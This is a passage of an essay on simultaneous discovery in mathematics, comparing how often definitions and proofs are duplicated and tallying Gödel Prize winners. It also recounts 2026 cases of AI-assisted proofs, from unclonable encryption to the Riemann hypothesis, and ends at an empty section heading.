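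Many of the first discoverers also delayed publishing their work or never published it. Newton waited more than twenty-five years to print his method, and Gauss never published his geometry. Dedekind waited fourteen years, and Post about twenty. A proof of a known conjecture is finished once it is correct, so its author has good reason to announce it. It is less clear when a framework is finished, and fewer people are waiting for it, which may be why authors delay publishing. In the probability model, this delay lengthens the independence window. Had Newton printed the tract of 1666, Leibniz would probably have read it in Paris before he began his own work, and historians would now list calculus as a singleton.

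## Whether new definitions are duplicated less often than proofs

Calculus and the other theories found more than once can't show how often people duplicate frameworks, because historians remember them partly for having several discoverers. The claim that people duplicate definitions less often than proofs can mean two things. It may mean that a smaller share of new definitions than of proved conjectures has a recorded independent second discoverer. Or it may mean that when someone introduces a definition, everyone else's combined rate of finding it is lower than their rate of proving a conjecture would be at the time of its first proof, so the world would have waited longer without that person.

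A framework can be duplicated more often than a proof even if others would take much longer to find it, because mathematicians who develop frameworks often publish slowly. Suppose other groups would find a certain proof at a combined rate of 0.4 a year, and the first group publishes six months after finishing. The chance of an independent second proof in that time is 18%. If others would find a framework at a rate of only 0.02 a year, but its author waits 25 years to publish, the chance of a second discovery is 39%. Frameworks like this would appear in lists of multiples about twice as often as such proofs, even though the expected delay without the first discoverer would be fifty years for the framework and two and a half for the proof.

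### Choosing a definition and recognising it

Mathematicians trying to prove a published conjecture are all working on the same problem, but someone who wants a better notion of space or privacy has to choose among many possible definitions, and no calculation will confirm the choice. They usually learn whether they chose well years later, when other people either prove theorems with the definition or ignore it.

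In the probability model, five groups that have just learned of an unlocking result, each with a solving rate of 0.2 a year, have a 33% chance of producing a second proof within six months of the first. Suppose instead that the groups are looking for a definition, that ten definitions would serve about equally well, and that each group is equally likely to choose any of them. The remaining groups finish as quickly as before, but each has only a one in ten chance of choosing the definition already found, so the chance of a match within six months falls to about 4%.

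Independent work on a definition is also harder to detect than independent work on a proof. A mathematician who is beaten to a proof still has a partial proof, but one who is working towards a definition and reads a good one will probably adopt it, and may not know afterwards how close they were to finding it.

The main reason to doubt the claim is that duplicated frameworks are harder to recognise than duplicated proofs, so the record may miss more of them. Nobody has measured how often specialists recognise either kind, but suppose 5% of proofs and 5% of frameworks have a second discoverer, and specialists recognise 95% of the duplicated proofs but only 30% of the duplicated frameworks. The recorded duplication rates would then be 4.75% for proofs and 1.5% for frameworks, a roughly threefold difference due entirely to recognition.

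Merged papers hide duplicated definitions as well as duplicated proofs. A reader of Lipton's blog post gave the example of alternating Turing machines. An ordinary guessing machine accepts its input if some sequence of guesses works. Ashok Chandra and Larry Stockmeyer defined a machine that can also require every choice to work, so its computation resembles a game in which one player needs an answer to each of the other's moves. Dexter Kozen defined essentially the same machine in a separate paper. The three then published a joint journal article, and someone who knew only that article would take them for ordinary collaborators.

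### Forcing, schemes and categories

If the claim about delay is right, there should be important frameworks that nobody else was close to developing. Mathematicians often name Paul Cohen's forcing, Alexander Grothendieck's schemes, and Samuel Eilenberg and Saunders Mac Lane's categories as examples.

Cohen invented forcing to deal with the continuum hypothesis, Georg Cantor's conjecture that every infinite set of real numbers is the same size as either the whole numbers or the set of all real numbers. David Hilbert put it first on his list of problems in 1900. Kurt Gödel proved in 1938 that the usual axioms of set theory cannot refute it, and in 1963 Cohen proved that they cannot establish it either. (Both results assume that the axioms do not contradict one another.)

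Cohen started with a collection of sets that satisfies the axioms and is small enough to list, and he set out to add new sets of whole numbers to it. He could not describe a new set completely from inside the collection, or it would have been there already, so he worked with finite pieces of information such as "5 is in and 7 is out". A piece forces a statement if the statement is true in every enlargement built from that piece. By extending the pieces step by step, Cohen settled every statement about the new sets and showed that the enlarged collection still satisfies the axioms. Adding enough sets this way produces more real numbers than the continuum hypothesis allows.

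Several people had come close to parts of Cohen's work. By his own later account, Gödel found in 1942 that the axiom of choice, a related assumption, does not follow from the other axioms in a simpler system called type theory, but he never published the proof. In the early 1950s John Shepherdson showed that Gödel's 1938 method could not settle the other half of the problem, which Cohen later rediscovered independently. In 1954 Stephen Kleene and Emil Post built sets of whole numbers from finite pieces to answer a question about computability. No one is known to have been close to combining these ideas before Cohen did. Dana Scott and Robert Solovay in the United States and Petr Vopěnka in Prague soon recast his method in similar algebraic terms.

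Cohen developed forcing to solve the best-known problem in set theory, so it is an odd example of a framework that had no rivals because it had no target. He seems to have had no competition for much the same reason as Andrew Wiles with Fermat's Last Theorem, which is that few people were equipped to make such a large advance.

Schemes had more obvious rivals. Algebraic geometry studies the shapes that polynomial equations define, and traditionally used complex numbers. According to the geometer Mumford, André Weil and Oscar Zariski had realised that much could be gained from other number systems, such as finite ones, but the foundations of this larger subject were unclear. The field also had a target in the conjectures Weil published in 1949, which linked number theory to topology. According to McLarty's *The Rising Sea* (2003), Jean-Pierre Serre took them up around 1953 and soon recruited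 Grothendieck.

Grothendieck attached a geometric object, called a scheme, to every commutative ring (a system in which one can add, subtract and multiply, and the order of multiplication doesn't matter). For the whole numbers, the points of the scheme are the primes and one extra point. The number 12 becomes a function whose value at a prime p is the remainder when 12 is divided by p, so it is zero at 2 and 3. Schemes also keep information that the older geometry lost. The line y = 0 touches the curve y = x² at a single point, where x² = 0. The scheme for this intersection has one point, but its ring contains a nonzero x whose square is zero, which shows that the line is tangent to the curve.

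The word "schéma" (scheme) was in use before it was defined. Le Bruyn, in *From Weil's foundations to schemes*, found it in a 1955 internal report by Bourbaki, a group of mostly French mathematicians who wrote textbooks together. McLarty describes the "schéma" current in Paris at about that time as an undefined idea, more or less whatever would improve on Weil's foundations. Claude Chevalley gave the word a narrower definition at about the same time, and Masayoshi Nagata extended it in Japan. Pierre Cartier later credited André Martineau with suggesting to Serre that any commutative ring could be used. This looks like a small race to define the concept, in which the mathematicians produced different versions.

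In *Quelques idées maîtresses de l'œuvre de A. Grothendieck*, Deligne counts schemes among four fundamental concepts that Grothendieck, his former teacher, created. That seems fair for the working theory, though others also wanted such a theory and had parts of the definition. Without Grothendieck, geometers would probably have had some usable version of schemes within a few years, but they might have waited much longer for the large theory he built on it.

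Deligne also quotes Grothendieck on two extreme ways to attack an unproved theorem. One is to treat it as a hard nut and open it with a hammer and chisel. The other, which Grothendieck preferred, is to soak the nut until the shell gives way, by building up general theory until the theorem follows easily. Someone who works this way produces definitions because of a conjecture. A rival can still prove the conjecture without the same definitions, as Bernard Dwork did in 1960 when he proved one of Weil's conjectures without using schemes.

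Categories come closest to the kind of example the claim needs. In the early 1940s, Eilenberg and Mac Lane wanted to define exactly what mathematicians meant by calling a correspondence "natural". For example, a finite-dimensional vector space V has the same dimension as V*, the space of linear functions from V to the numbers, so the two can be matched, but only after choosing coordinates. Matching V with (V*)* requires no such choice, because each vector v can be sent to the rule "evaluate the function at v". To define this difference, Eilenberg and Mac Lane needed functors, which translate one kind of structure into another, and to define functors they needed categories, which are collections of objects with maps that can be composed.

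Eilenberg and Mac Lane published the definition of a category in 1945, and Mac Lane later recalled that they did not expect the subject to need many more papers. No one else is known to have been about to define a category, though the idea had precursors. At Göttingen, where Mac Lane had studied, Emmy Noether had taught algebraists to pay attention to the maps between structures. Eilenberg and Mac Lane presented their work as continuing Felix Klein's programme of 1872, which classified geometries by their transformations. Bourbaki was also developing a general theory of structures, and in 1948 Pierre Samuel, a member of the group, described "universal" constructions that mathematicians now explain with categories. Others were therefore working on related problems with a different framework, and it is hard to say how long they would have taken to see a need for categories.

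### Discoveries that nobody else was near

In 2024 John Wentworth, an American who works on the mathematical theory of agents, asked readers of an online forum for discoveries that nobody else had been close to making. He argued that lists of multiples are the right thing to study for learning which parts of history were predictable, but that people who want their own research to make a difference should study singletons, because finding a result first changes little if someone else would soon have found it. He knew of no list of singletons.

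He suggested four examples: Claude Shannon's information theory, special relativity, penicillin and Louis Pasteur's germ theory of disease. Readers added mathematical ones, including Cantor's set theory, Évariste Galois's work on groups, Noether's theorem on symmetry in physics, Grothendieck's work and Scott Garrabrant's logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements nobody has proved or refuted.

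Other readers disputed many of these. One quoted a letter in which Einstein wrote that special relativity had been "ripe for discovery in 1905". Some of the suggestions came from AI models, and the reader who posted them had first removed several he knew to be multiples. The cosmic microwave background, radiation left over from the early universe, stayed on the list until someone pointed out that a group at Princeton was already preparing to look for it.

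Whether Shannon's information theory was duplicated depends on which parts of it one counts. The closest work Wentworth knew of came some twenty years earlier and lacked Shannon's main ideas. But Norbert Wiener wrote in 1948, the year Shannon published, that the idea of measuring information statistically had occurred to Ronald Fisher, Shannon and himself at about the same time. Several engineers also published formulas that year resembling Shannon's for how much a noisy channel can carry. Only Shannon is known to have proved that a suitable code allows almost error-free messages at any rate below that limit. In this case, as far as is known, the definition was duplicated but the proof was not, which is the reverse of what the claim predicts.

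One reader objected, much as Merton had argued, that singletons are very hard to verify because close rivals may never publish. The exception is a discovery that everyone neglects for a long time. Gregor Mendel published his laws of inheritance in 1866, and nobody found them again until 1900. But biologists noticed his paper only when others were reaching the same laws, so biology may have gained almost nothing from his 34-year lead.

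The same reader listed evidence that might be convincing. All the specialists in a small field might testify that they had not been close, though he distrusted even this, since people can be gracious and may not know what their own students would have done the following year. Or someone might find a lost manuscript decades later and immediately recognize it as a major advance.

Galois comes close to this last case. He died in 1832, and Joseph Liouville published Galois's main papers in 1846. Nobody else is known to have found his theory in those fourteen years, and mathematicians then built on it, so they seem to have got something from Galois that they would not otherwise have had by 1846. But Niels Abel was also working on which polynomial equations can be solved using roots when he died in 1829. He had already proved that no general formula of this kind exists for the fifth degree. If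 Abel had lived, the theory might have appeared much sooner.

Readers also argued about whether only the Greeks worked out that the Earth is a sphere. Chinese scholars apparently did not reach the idea in the two thousand years before Western contact. Some readers took this as strong evidence of a long delay. Another thought two examples were too few to tell whether the Greeks were unusually observant or the Chinese unusually slow, which seems right to me.

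A further reply was that short delays may matter too. If important discoveries have to come in sequence, someone who makes one a year earlier also brings forward everything that depends on it.

### A tally of the Gödel Prize

Examples picked from memory tend to favour one side or the other, so it helps to use a list compiled for another purpose. The European Association for Theoretical Computer Science (EATCS) and SIGACT, a group within the Association for Computing Machinery, have awarded the Gödel Prize every year since 1993 to outstanding papers in theoretical computer science. Several papers may share the prize, so the list of winners includes some cases of independent discovery. EATCS's *Gödel Prize (together with ACM SIGACT)* lists the winners up to 2026.

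The classification below is this report's own. "Question" means the work mainly answered a question the field had already asked, including whether a known task can be done faster. "Concept" means it mainly introduced a definition, model or method. An award is concurrent if it went to separate groups who independently reached nearly the same result. A question mark means the classification is uncertain.

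| Year | Work | Type | Concurrent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Interactive proofs | Concept | Yes? |
| 1994 | Limits of shallow circuits | Question | No |
| 1995 | Complements of problems in NL | Question | Yes |
| 1996 | Markov chains and approximating the permanent | Question? | No |
| 1997 | Knowledge in distributed systems | Concept | No |
| 1998 | The power of counting solutions | Question | No |
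| 1999 | Factoring with a quantum computer | Question | No |
| 2000 | Temporal logic and automata | Concept | No |
| 2001 | The PCP theorem on checking proofs | Question? | No? |
| 2002 | Equivalence of pushdown automata | Question | No |
| 2003 | The AdaBoost learning algorithm | Concept? | No |
| 2004 | Topology in distributed computing | Question | Yes |
| 2005 | Streaming algorithms | Concept | No |
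| 2006 | A fast test for primes | Question | No |
| 2007 | Natural proofs | Concept | No |
| 2008 | Smoothed analysis of algorithms | Concept | No |
| 2009 | Zig-zag product; connectivity with little memory | Question? | No |
| 2010 | Nearly shortest tours in the plane | Question | Yes |
| 2011 | Exact limits on approximation | Question | No |
| 2012 | Algorithmic game theory | Concept | No? |
| 2013 | Cryptography from pairings | Question? | No |
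| 2014 | Combining ranked lists | Concept? | No |
| 2015 | Fast solvers for Laplacian equations | Question | No |
| 2016 | Concurrent separation logic | Concept | No |
| 2017 | Differential privacy | Concept | No |
| 2018 | The learning-with-errors problem | Concept | No |
| 2019 | A new proof of the PCP theorem | Question? | No |
| 2020 | A constructive Lovász local lemma | Question | No |
| 2021 | Counting solutions to constraints | Question | No |
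| 2022 | Efficient computing on encrypted data | Question | No |
| 2023 | Limits of linear programs for hard problems | Question | No |
| 2024 | Circuit limits from faster algorithms | Question? | No |
| 2025 | Random bits from two weak sources | Question | No |
| 2026 | Robust learning in high dimensions | Question? | No |

Three of the 22 question awards (14%) were concurrent, as was one of the 12 concept awards (8%). The difference fits the claim but is very weak evidence for it. If four concurrent awards fell at random among the 34, at most one would be for a concept 56% of the time. All four would be for questions about one time in six.

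How the doubtful awards are classified can also change the comparison. ACM SIGACT's *The 2026 Gödel Prize is awarded to* (2026) credits that year's winning paper with resolving "a longstanding problem" and with introducing tools and ideas that became central to later work. Counting all seven doubtful question awards as concept awards makes the rates 20% for questions and 5% for concepts. Counting the two doubtful concept awards as question awards instead makes them 12.5% and 10%.

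Deciding what was concurrent is sometimes just as hard. The 2010 award is clear because Communications of the ACM reported that it was for a "concurrent discovery". Lipton also calls the work behind the 2001 award concurrent, but the papers have authors in common and build on one another. In 2012 three groups shared the prize for founding algorithmic game theory, and each had asked a different question about what happens when the users of a system act selfishly. If the 2001 and 2012 awards both count as concurrent, the rates are 18% for questions and 17% for concepts.

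The only award for a concept introduced concurrently was for interactive proofs. In an interactive proof, a checker with limited computing power flips coins and questions a prover with unlimited computing power. László Babai arrived at the idea from problems about groups, and later published on it with Shlomo Moran. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff wanted to measure how much knowledge a proof gives away. Both versions appeared at the same conference in 1985. In Babai's version the prover sees the coin flips, while in the other the checker can hide them. In 1986 Goldwasser and Michael Sipser proved that hiding the flips adds no real power, since any proof that uses hidden flips can be converted into one with visible flips and only a little more interaction. Without that theorem, a historian might well have counted the two versions as different definitions.

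It is less certain that Goldwasser's and Babai's groups worked independently. Lipton reports that the paper by Goldwasser and her colleagues was out in 1982, and that Ken Regan heard people praising it at a conference in Sweden in 1983. If Babai had heard of it too, the table has no concurrent concepts, and its three concurrent awards all fall among the questions. That would happen by chance about a quarter of the time.

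The list also leaves out rivals who didn't share a prize. One of Lipton's readers recalled that the 2004 result came "in threes", but only two of the three groups shared the award. In 2005, Omer Reingold showed how to find a path through a network with very little memory, and Vladimir Trifonov independently came close to the same bound. Kevin Lai, Anup Rao and Santosh Vempala presented a similar but weaker version of the 2026 winners' result at the same conference in 2016. Among the concept awards, the 2014 winners wrote in their paper that at least three groups had independently discovered the paper's main algorithm. Counting the 2009, 2014 and 2026 awards as duplicated brings the rates to 23% for questions and 17% for concepts.

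EATCS's rules also affect the sample. Papers qualify only if their main results first appeared less than fourteen years before the award, a limit the organisers chose because people cannot always judge fundamental work at once. Some definitions take longer than that to prove useful, so the sample would miss them. A committee can also honour a second discoverer only if it recognises the work as the same, so the prize is subject to the same recognition problem that makes frameworks hard to count.

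### Needs that people already felt

The division between questions and concepts may be the wrong one. Concurrent separation logic, for example, is a set of rules for reasoning about programs that run at the same time and share memory. EATCS's *2016 Gödel Prize* (2016) honours its "invention", but also describes the problems it dealt with as ones that experts had regarded as unsolved for thirty years. Its inventors had to create a concept, but people already knew one was needed, as they did with forcing and schemes.

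Privacy in published data was another existing need that led to more than one definition. In 1998 Pierangela Samarati and Latanya Sweeney proposed k-anonymity, which requires each person's identifying details to match those of at least k − 1 others in the table. This fails if all k people have the same illness, because anyone who knows that a neighbour is among them learns the diagnosis. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith defined in 2006, instead limits how much one person's record can affect a published result. Adding or removing the record may change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, which is about 1.1 if ε is 0.1. Because the two definitions are not equivalent, a count of duplicates would treat them as separate discoveries, even though both were meant to meet the same need.

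For a definition of this kind, the delay depends on whether the substitutes would have been good enough. If nobody had thought of differential privacy, people would still have had k-anonymity and attempts to repair it, but perhaps not the same guarantee. The joint solving rate can be high for some answer to a felt need and low for the best answer.

Other definitions answer questions that nobody had asked before. Mathematicians had not been looking for a definition of a category, so a historian would not know whose notebooks to search for rival versions. Such definitions should be duplicated least often, but some have been. Babai reached interactive proofs from a different problem than Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff did, and Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin also came to algorithmic complexity from different problems. They seem to have arrived at the same ideas because they could all use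 a fairly new one, randomised computation in the first case and the universal machine in the second.

Complaints printed before the definition appeared can often help tell the two kinds apart. If there were many, other people were probably working toward the same definition, whether or not they published. If there were none, the discoverer may well have been alone, but it is also less clear that anyone needed the definition. One of Wentworth's readers made this point about surreal numbers, an enormous number system that came out of John Conway's study of games. The reader wrote that they felt more like an invention than a discovery, and that since not much else had been built on them, their effect might be small even if nobody else would have found them. Another reader thought they might still have an effect in the future.

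## When several people put the same problem to AI systems

By 2026 a mathematician could give an open problem to a commercial AI system and sometimes get a proof back. When a company releases a better system, everyone who pays for it gains the same ability on the same day. In the probability model, this works like an unlocking result that nobody has to study first, so ties should become more common among people who think to ask the same question.

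### Two papers in one day

In July 2026 two groups asked the same question about unclonable encryption, which hides a message in qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits. Because nobody can make an exact copy of an unknown qubit, it should be possible to encrypt a message so that a thief can't split the encrypted message into two parts that both reveal the original once the key is known. Daniel Gottesman raised the idea in 2003, and Anne Broadbent and Sébastien Lord introduced the modern framework in 2019.

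In the standard test, an attacker intercepts one encrypted bit and divides it between two people, Bob and Charlie, who can't communicate afterwards. Both then receive the key, and both must name the bit. They can always succeed half the time, for instance if Bob gets everything and Charlie guesses. The open question was whether an efficient scheme could keep their success rate almost exactly at one half. Earlier schemes were slow to run, needed extra assumptions, or allowed an advantage over one half that shrank too slowly.

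The scheme in both papers uses n qubits. One can measure a qubit in three standard ways, called X, Y and Z, each of which gives +1 or −1. For every qubit the key lists X, Y, Z or "ignore", and the only forbidden key is the one that ignores them all. The sender picks random signs for the other qubits, with a product of +1 to send a 0 and −1 to send a 1, and prepares each qubit so that the measurement in the key gives the chosen sign. Anyone with the key can make the measurements and multiply the results. The theorem is that Bob and Charlie both succeed with probability at most

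1/2 + (1/2)√(2^n/(4^n − 1)).

With 20 qubits that is about 50.05%.

The proof has to allow for cases in which only one of them is right. Let b be twice Bob's chance of being right, minus 1, let c be the same for Charlie, and let d be twice the chance that they disagree. Then both are right with probability 1/2 + (b + c − d)/4. If the attacker tosses a coin to decide who gets the qubits, each is right three times in four, so b and c are both 1/2. But they disagree half the time, so d is 1 and they have no advantage. In the proof, matrices replace the three numbers. Two keys chosen at random require incompatible measurements about half the time, so most of the terms in the product of Bob's matrix and Charlie's cancel. Giving more weight to the cases in which they agree does not increase the product. A matrix version of (x + y)² = (x − y)² + 4xy then turns the bound on the product into a bound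 on b + c − d.

Seyoon Ragavan, a doctoral student at MIT, had tried and failed to solve the problem a couple of years earlier. According to Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem*, he and Amit Sahai of UCLA both heard it posed at a talk in Berkeley that July. Ragavan gave it to GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, a new OpenAI system that runs four AI agents in parallel by default. He let it work for two hours at a time and redirected it between rounds. Ragavan writes in *Efficient Unclonable Encryption from Pauli Eigenstates* (2026) that the early rounds gave only weak bounds, that he pushed the agents towards simpler methods, and that they found a complete proof in the sixth round. Sahai and Prabhanjan Ananth of UC Santa Barbara gave the same problem to the same model through a UCLA system that makes AI models propose solutions and criticise them.

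Ananth and Sahai submitted their paper to arXiv at 10:35 on a Thursday morning, and Ragavan submitted his 3 hours and 18 minutes later. Neither paper was public when Yao-Ting Lin, Ananth's student and Ragavan's friend, noticed the overlap and put the two sides in touch. The submission times are a rough guide to when each side had its proof, since Ragavan had already sent his to Lin that day.

Ragavan calls the other side's construction and proof "essentially identical" to his own, apart from one lemma. His proof of the lemma counts which measurements are compatible, while theirs uses the fact that the matrices for different keys are, in a precise sense, at right angles. The merged paper, *Unconditional Unclonable Encryption* (Ananth, Ragavan and Sahai, 2026), includes both proofs of the lemma and describes the two sides' conversations with the model as "concurrent and independent".

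Just before posting, Ananth remembered having seen the scheme somewhere, and it turned out that Broadbent and several collaborators had published nearly the same construction earlier in the year. Their version allowed only keys whose measurements all conflict with one another, which keeps the number of keys small. They conjectured that the attacker's advantage shrinks like 1/√n, proved this for up to three qubits and had numerical evidence for up to eight. The model allowed every key and proved a much stronger bound. Broadbent told Scientific American that in hindsight it was "an obvious thing to look into".

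Neither paper had been peer reviewed when the story appeared, but Broadbent and another specialist, Andrea Coladangelo, found the results convincing. The merged paper comes with code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. The code covers the claims that decryption works and that the scheme is secure, but not that encryption is efficient, which is easy to see from the construction.

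There may have been a third discoverer. Before the end of July, Pierre Botteron, Sébastien Designolle and Omar Fawzi posted an analysis of a broad family of schemes that includes this one. Ananth and colleagues call that work concurrent and independent, while *Decisional Monogamy-of-Entanglement for Coset States and Applications to Unclonable Cryptography* (2026) describes it as generalising Ananth and Sahai's proof. Botteron and colleagues may have started independently and used that proof once it appeared.

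The same small field produced another cluster in August. Coladangelo, Qipeng Liu and Ziyi Xie proved that if an attacker can't get both receivers to recover a whole random string, the receivers also can't both guess whether a random selection of its digits adds up to an odd or an even number. Their proof gives an efficient conversion between the two kinds of attack. Ananth proved a similar result without the efficiency. *Decisional Monogamy-of-Entanglement for Coset States and Applications to Unclonable Cryptography* lists both as concurrent with its own results.

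### Two users of one model

The two July papers meet the definition of a simultaneous proof, because they prove the same statement and each side had its proof before it heard of the other's. The two sides shared a talk, the published literature and a product that anyone could buy.

Their independence is still unusual. When Cook and Levin reached the same theorem, their different definitions were part of the evidence that neither had copied the other, and a close match between their proofs would have raised suspicion. Two people who question the same model may get the same argument without any contact, so a close match is no longer much evidence of copying. However, conversations with a model leave dated logs, which would have been useful to historians studying earlier ties.

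Sharing a model also changes what we can infer from a tie about the difficulty of a problem. Suppose a model solves half of the problems of a certain kind. If each attempt has an even chance of success, then after one team succeeds, a second team has a 50% chance of doing so, and the chance that five teams all fail is about 3%. But if the model always solves half of the problems and never solves the others, every team will get the same result as the first. The truth is probably somewhere in between. Ragavan and Sahai had nearly the same proof from two quite different workflows, which suggests that this problem was closer to the second case.

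So if Ragavan had not worked on the problem that month, the theorem would have been proved just as soon. If neither side had tried, someone else who had heard the talk would probably have asked the same model within weeks. "I mean, everybody has access to it," Ananth said. Without the model, the wait could have been much longer, since able people had been working on related questions for years. Most of the time saved is therefore due to the model and to the people who had defined the problem and published many partial results.

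Access is not quite as equal as Ananth's remark suggests. A British government research programme paid for Ragavan's subscription to the more expensive version of ChatGPT, and a trading firm paid for his access to a rival system. Broadbent told Scientific American that she worries about "haves and have-nots", and that these systems can do work she would normally give to graduate students.

### Repeating a result that is already public

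On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. A square grid with spacing 1 has about 2n such pairs. A grid with spacing 1/5 has about 6n, because 3² + 4² = 5² gives most points twelve others at distance 1. With finer grids the number of pairs per point keeps growing, but more slowly than any fixed power of n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better. He also noticed that the number of pairs can't exceed a constant multiple of n^(3/2), because two circles of radius 1 meet in at most two points.

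The model used ideas from a distant part of mathematics to find arrangements with at least n^(1+ε) pairs for some fixed ε above zero. OpenAI (2026) quotes a standard reference book that calls this possibly the best-known problem in combinatorial geometry. Nine mathematicians, including Alon and Bloom, checked the argument and published a "human-digested" version, which they describe as somewhat simpler and somewhat more general than the model's. The disproof was itself an unlocking result. According to Quanta Magazine, other people used related techniques to solve other important problems within days, and substantially improved the original result within weeks.

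Anthropic, a rival company, then said that its model Claude Mythos could also solve the problem. In the test described in The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem*, isolated copies of the model worked on the problem, one copy summarised their ideas, and further copies continued from the summary. The model often took a different route from OpenAI's, and reportedly found OpenAI's solution as well. An Anthropic engineer praised a "cute, simple proof", while the mathematician Daniel Litt, one of the nine, called the result "a bit worse" than OpenAI's.

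Isolating the copies would stop them from reading OpenAI's proof, but the people who set the test already knew that the conjecture was false and that the problem was within reach of an AI system. That is more than the single bit of communication that worried Lipton. Suppose a system can solve one in fifty famous open problems. A company would need about fifty attempts to find that problem, but only one if it had read the news. The engineer also saw a sign of "serious overhang", meaning that AI systems can already solve problems that nobody has thought to give them. A test on a problem chosen after it was solved is weak evidence for this, but if the engineer is right, OpenAI brought the disproof forward by less than it seems.

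The prime gap problem raised the same difficulty. Since 2014, the best proven bound had been that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 246. In 2026 a young mathematician, Julia Stadlmann, published a new proof. She had been working in the area for some time, and *Bounded gaps between primes* (2026) cites her 2025 article on the subject. Mint reports that within days several AI companies announced numerically stronger results. Terence Tao wrote that he was relieved she had managed to publish before the problem was "contaminated".

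Contamination does the most harm to whoever announces second. If the companies had announced first, Stadlmann could have finished the same proof on the same day without any help, and few people would have been sure that she had done it alone. It matters less for the companies, because nobody supposes that their systems had been working on her problem for years. Their stronger numbers could also easily have come from building on her method. Once a method for bounding gaps is public, other people can usually tune it, as they did with Zhang's 2013 bound of 70 million. The AI results show how quickly a system can do the tuning, but not how long the problem would have stayed open without Stadlmann.

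### Navier–Stokes

Even an inaccurate rumour can start a race. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how the velocity and pressure of a fluid change over time. One of the Clay Institute's million-dollar Millennium problems is to determine whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smoothly can break down, with some quantity becoming infinite after a finite time. Under the official rules, several kinds of answer qualify, including an example of breakdown in a fluid on which a smooth outside force acts.

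OpenAI announced such an example in September 2026. Awan (2026) recounts the events in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?*, drawing on the company's report. On 1 September OpenAI heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium problems, and it set a newly trained, unreleased model to work on all those still open. Nearly a hundred agents spent about fifty hours on a question about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without internal friction. Their result persuaded the company to move agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes. About 10,000 agents took part in all, producing some 130 billion tokens (fragments of words). They had a proposed solution 88 hours after the start and took another 17 hours to formalize it in Lean.

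The rumours were really about Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic who had co-written the second proof on Hilbert's tenth problem. They had shown that a fluid obeying the Euler equations can break down under a smooth force, and had checked this in Lean, but they had not solved Navier–Stokes. The exaggerated report encouraged a rival, unlike the misleading counterexample that Selberg used in 1948 to discourage one. OpenAI might well have tried the Millennium problems without the rumours, since its new model was doing well in other tests, but they influenced when it did so.

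The dispute that followed was partly about credit and partly about data. Buckmaster and Alpöge had used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, and Buckmaster said they had put drafts into Codex. He asked whether OpenAI's model had been trained on them, but accused nobody. OpenAI later said that his prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the system, and that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the unpublished work. Awan sees no basis for saying that OpenAI copied anything, which seems right on the evidence so far.

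Still, this is a new way for one side's work to reach the other. Erdős learned of Selberg's formula because Turán mentioned it in a lecture, and several people who attended could later confirm this. But only the company can check whether its model learned from a customer's drafts, so the third test of independence, who had access to the shared work, now sometimes depends on the word of one of the rivals.

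On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a solution that Understanding AI describes as stronger than OpenAI's. The two results are not a simultaneous proof, because the statements differ and Buckmaster and Alpöge had known for more than two months that a solution existed. But they had already been working on a rival proof in September. If they would have finished by November anyway, OpenAI's 10,000 agents brought the first solution forward by about ten weeks.

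### The Riemann hypothesis

The announcement about Navier–Stokes drew little attention because Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on the same day. The hypothesis is that every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, except those at the negative even numbers, which barely affect the count of primes. It comes from the 1859 paper that Hadamard and de la Vallée Poussin built on. If it is true, the ripple that each zero adds to the weighted count of the primes up to x has a height of at most about 10^8 when x is 10^16.

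AI systems had been making progress on the problem for months. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that a member of staff had asked an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. It failed, but it raised the proportion of zeros known to satisfy the hypothesis. Alpöge and Ralph Furman's preprint from that month puts the proportion at more than two thirds, up from the two fifths that Brian Conrey had proved long before. Others followed with a new proof of the two-thirds result in September and a slight improvement, to 67.35%, in October, according to *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026).

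Meanwhile, an OpenAI preprint dated 30 September gave a proof that no zero has a real part above 7/8. With x at 10^16, this limits each ripple to about 10^14. Nobody had previously excluded zeros from any strip of this kind. *Amplified moments and a refinement of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) cites an improvement posted by 8 October. Alpöge has acknowledged that he recognised in OpenAI's published work a simpler form of the method he needed, so the two companies' systems were not working in isolation.

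He developed his proof with an internal version of Claude. It came as about 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note, and he says he had it late on 15 November. He chose the approach, and wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", partly because he had little mastery of some of the mathematics. International Business Times' *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that he credits Claude with one crucial choice, the length of a chain of constructions called theta lifts.

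A day later the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, which maintain the language and its main library of mathematics, certified the proof. According to Mint (2026), several independent programs checked every step, including two that have themselves been proved never to accept a false argument. The programs ran on an exported copy so that hidden code in the original files couldn't interfere.

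A computer check of this kind can fail if the formal statement doesn't mean what people think it means. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the library already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, and that two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it. The certificate covers the original hypothesis, and Alpöge also claims an extension to a wider family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions.

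The criticism has not concerned the proof's correctness. No readable account of the proof had appeared by December, and James Maynard, who was delighted that the problem was solved, found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* quotes Alpöge describing the code as "full of garbage obviously, but compiles." He also had to explain that his figure of 250,000 pages for a written version was a joke. The announcement came the week Anthropic's shares began trading. The Clay Institute, whose rules require publication, two years of scrutiny and general acceptance, has not decided whether he can receive the prize.

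#### Masullo's draft

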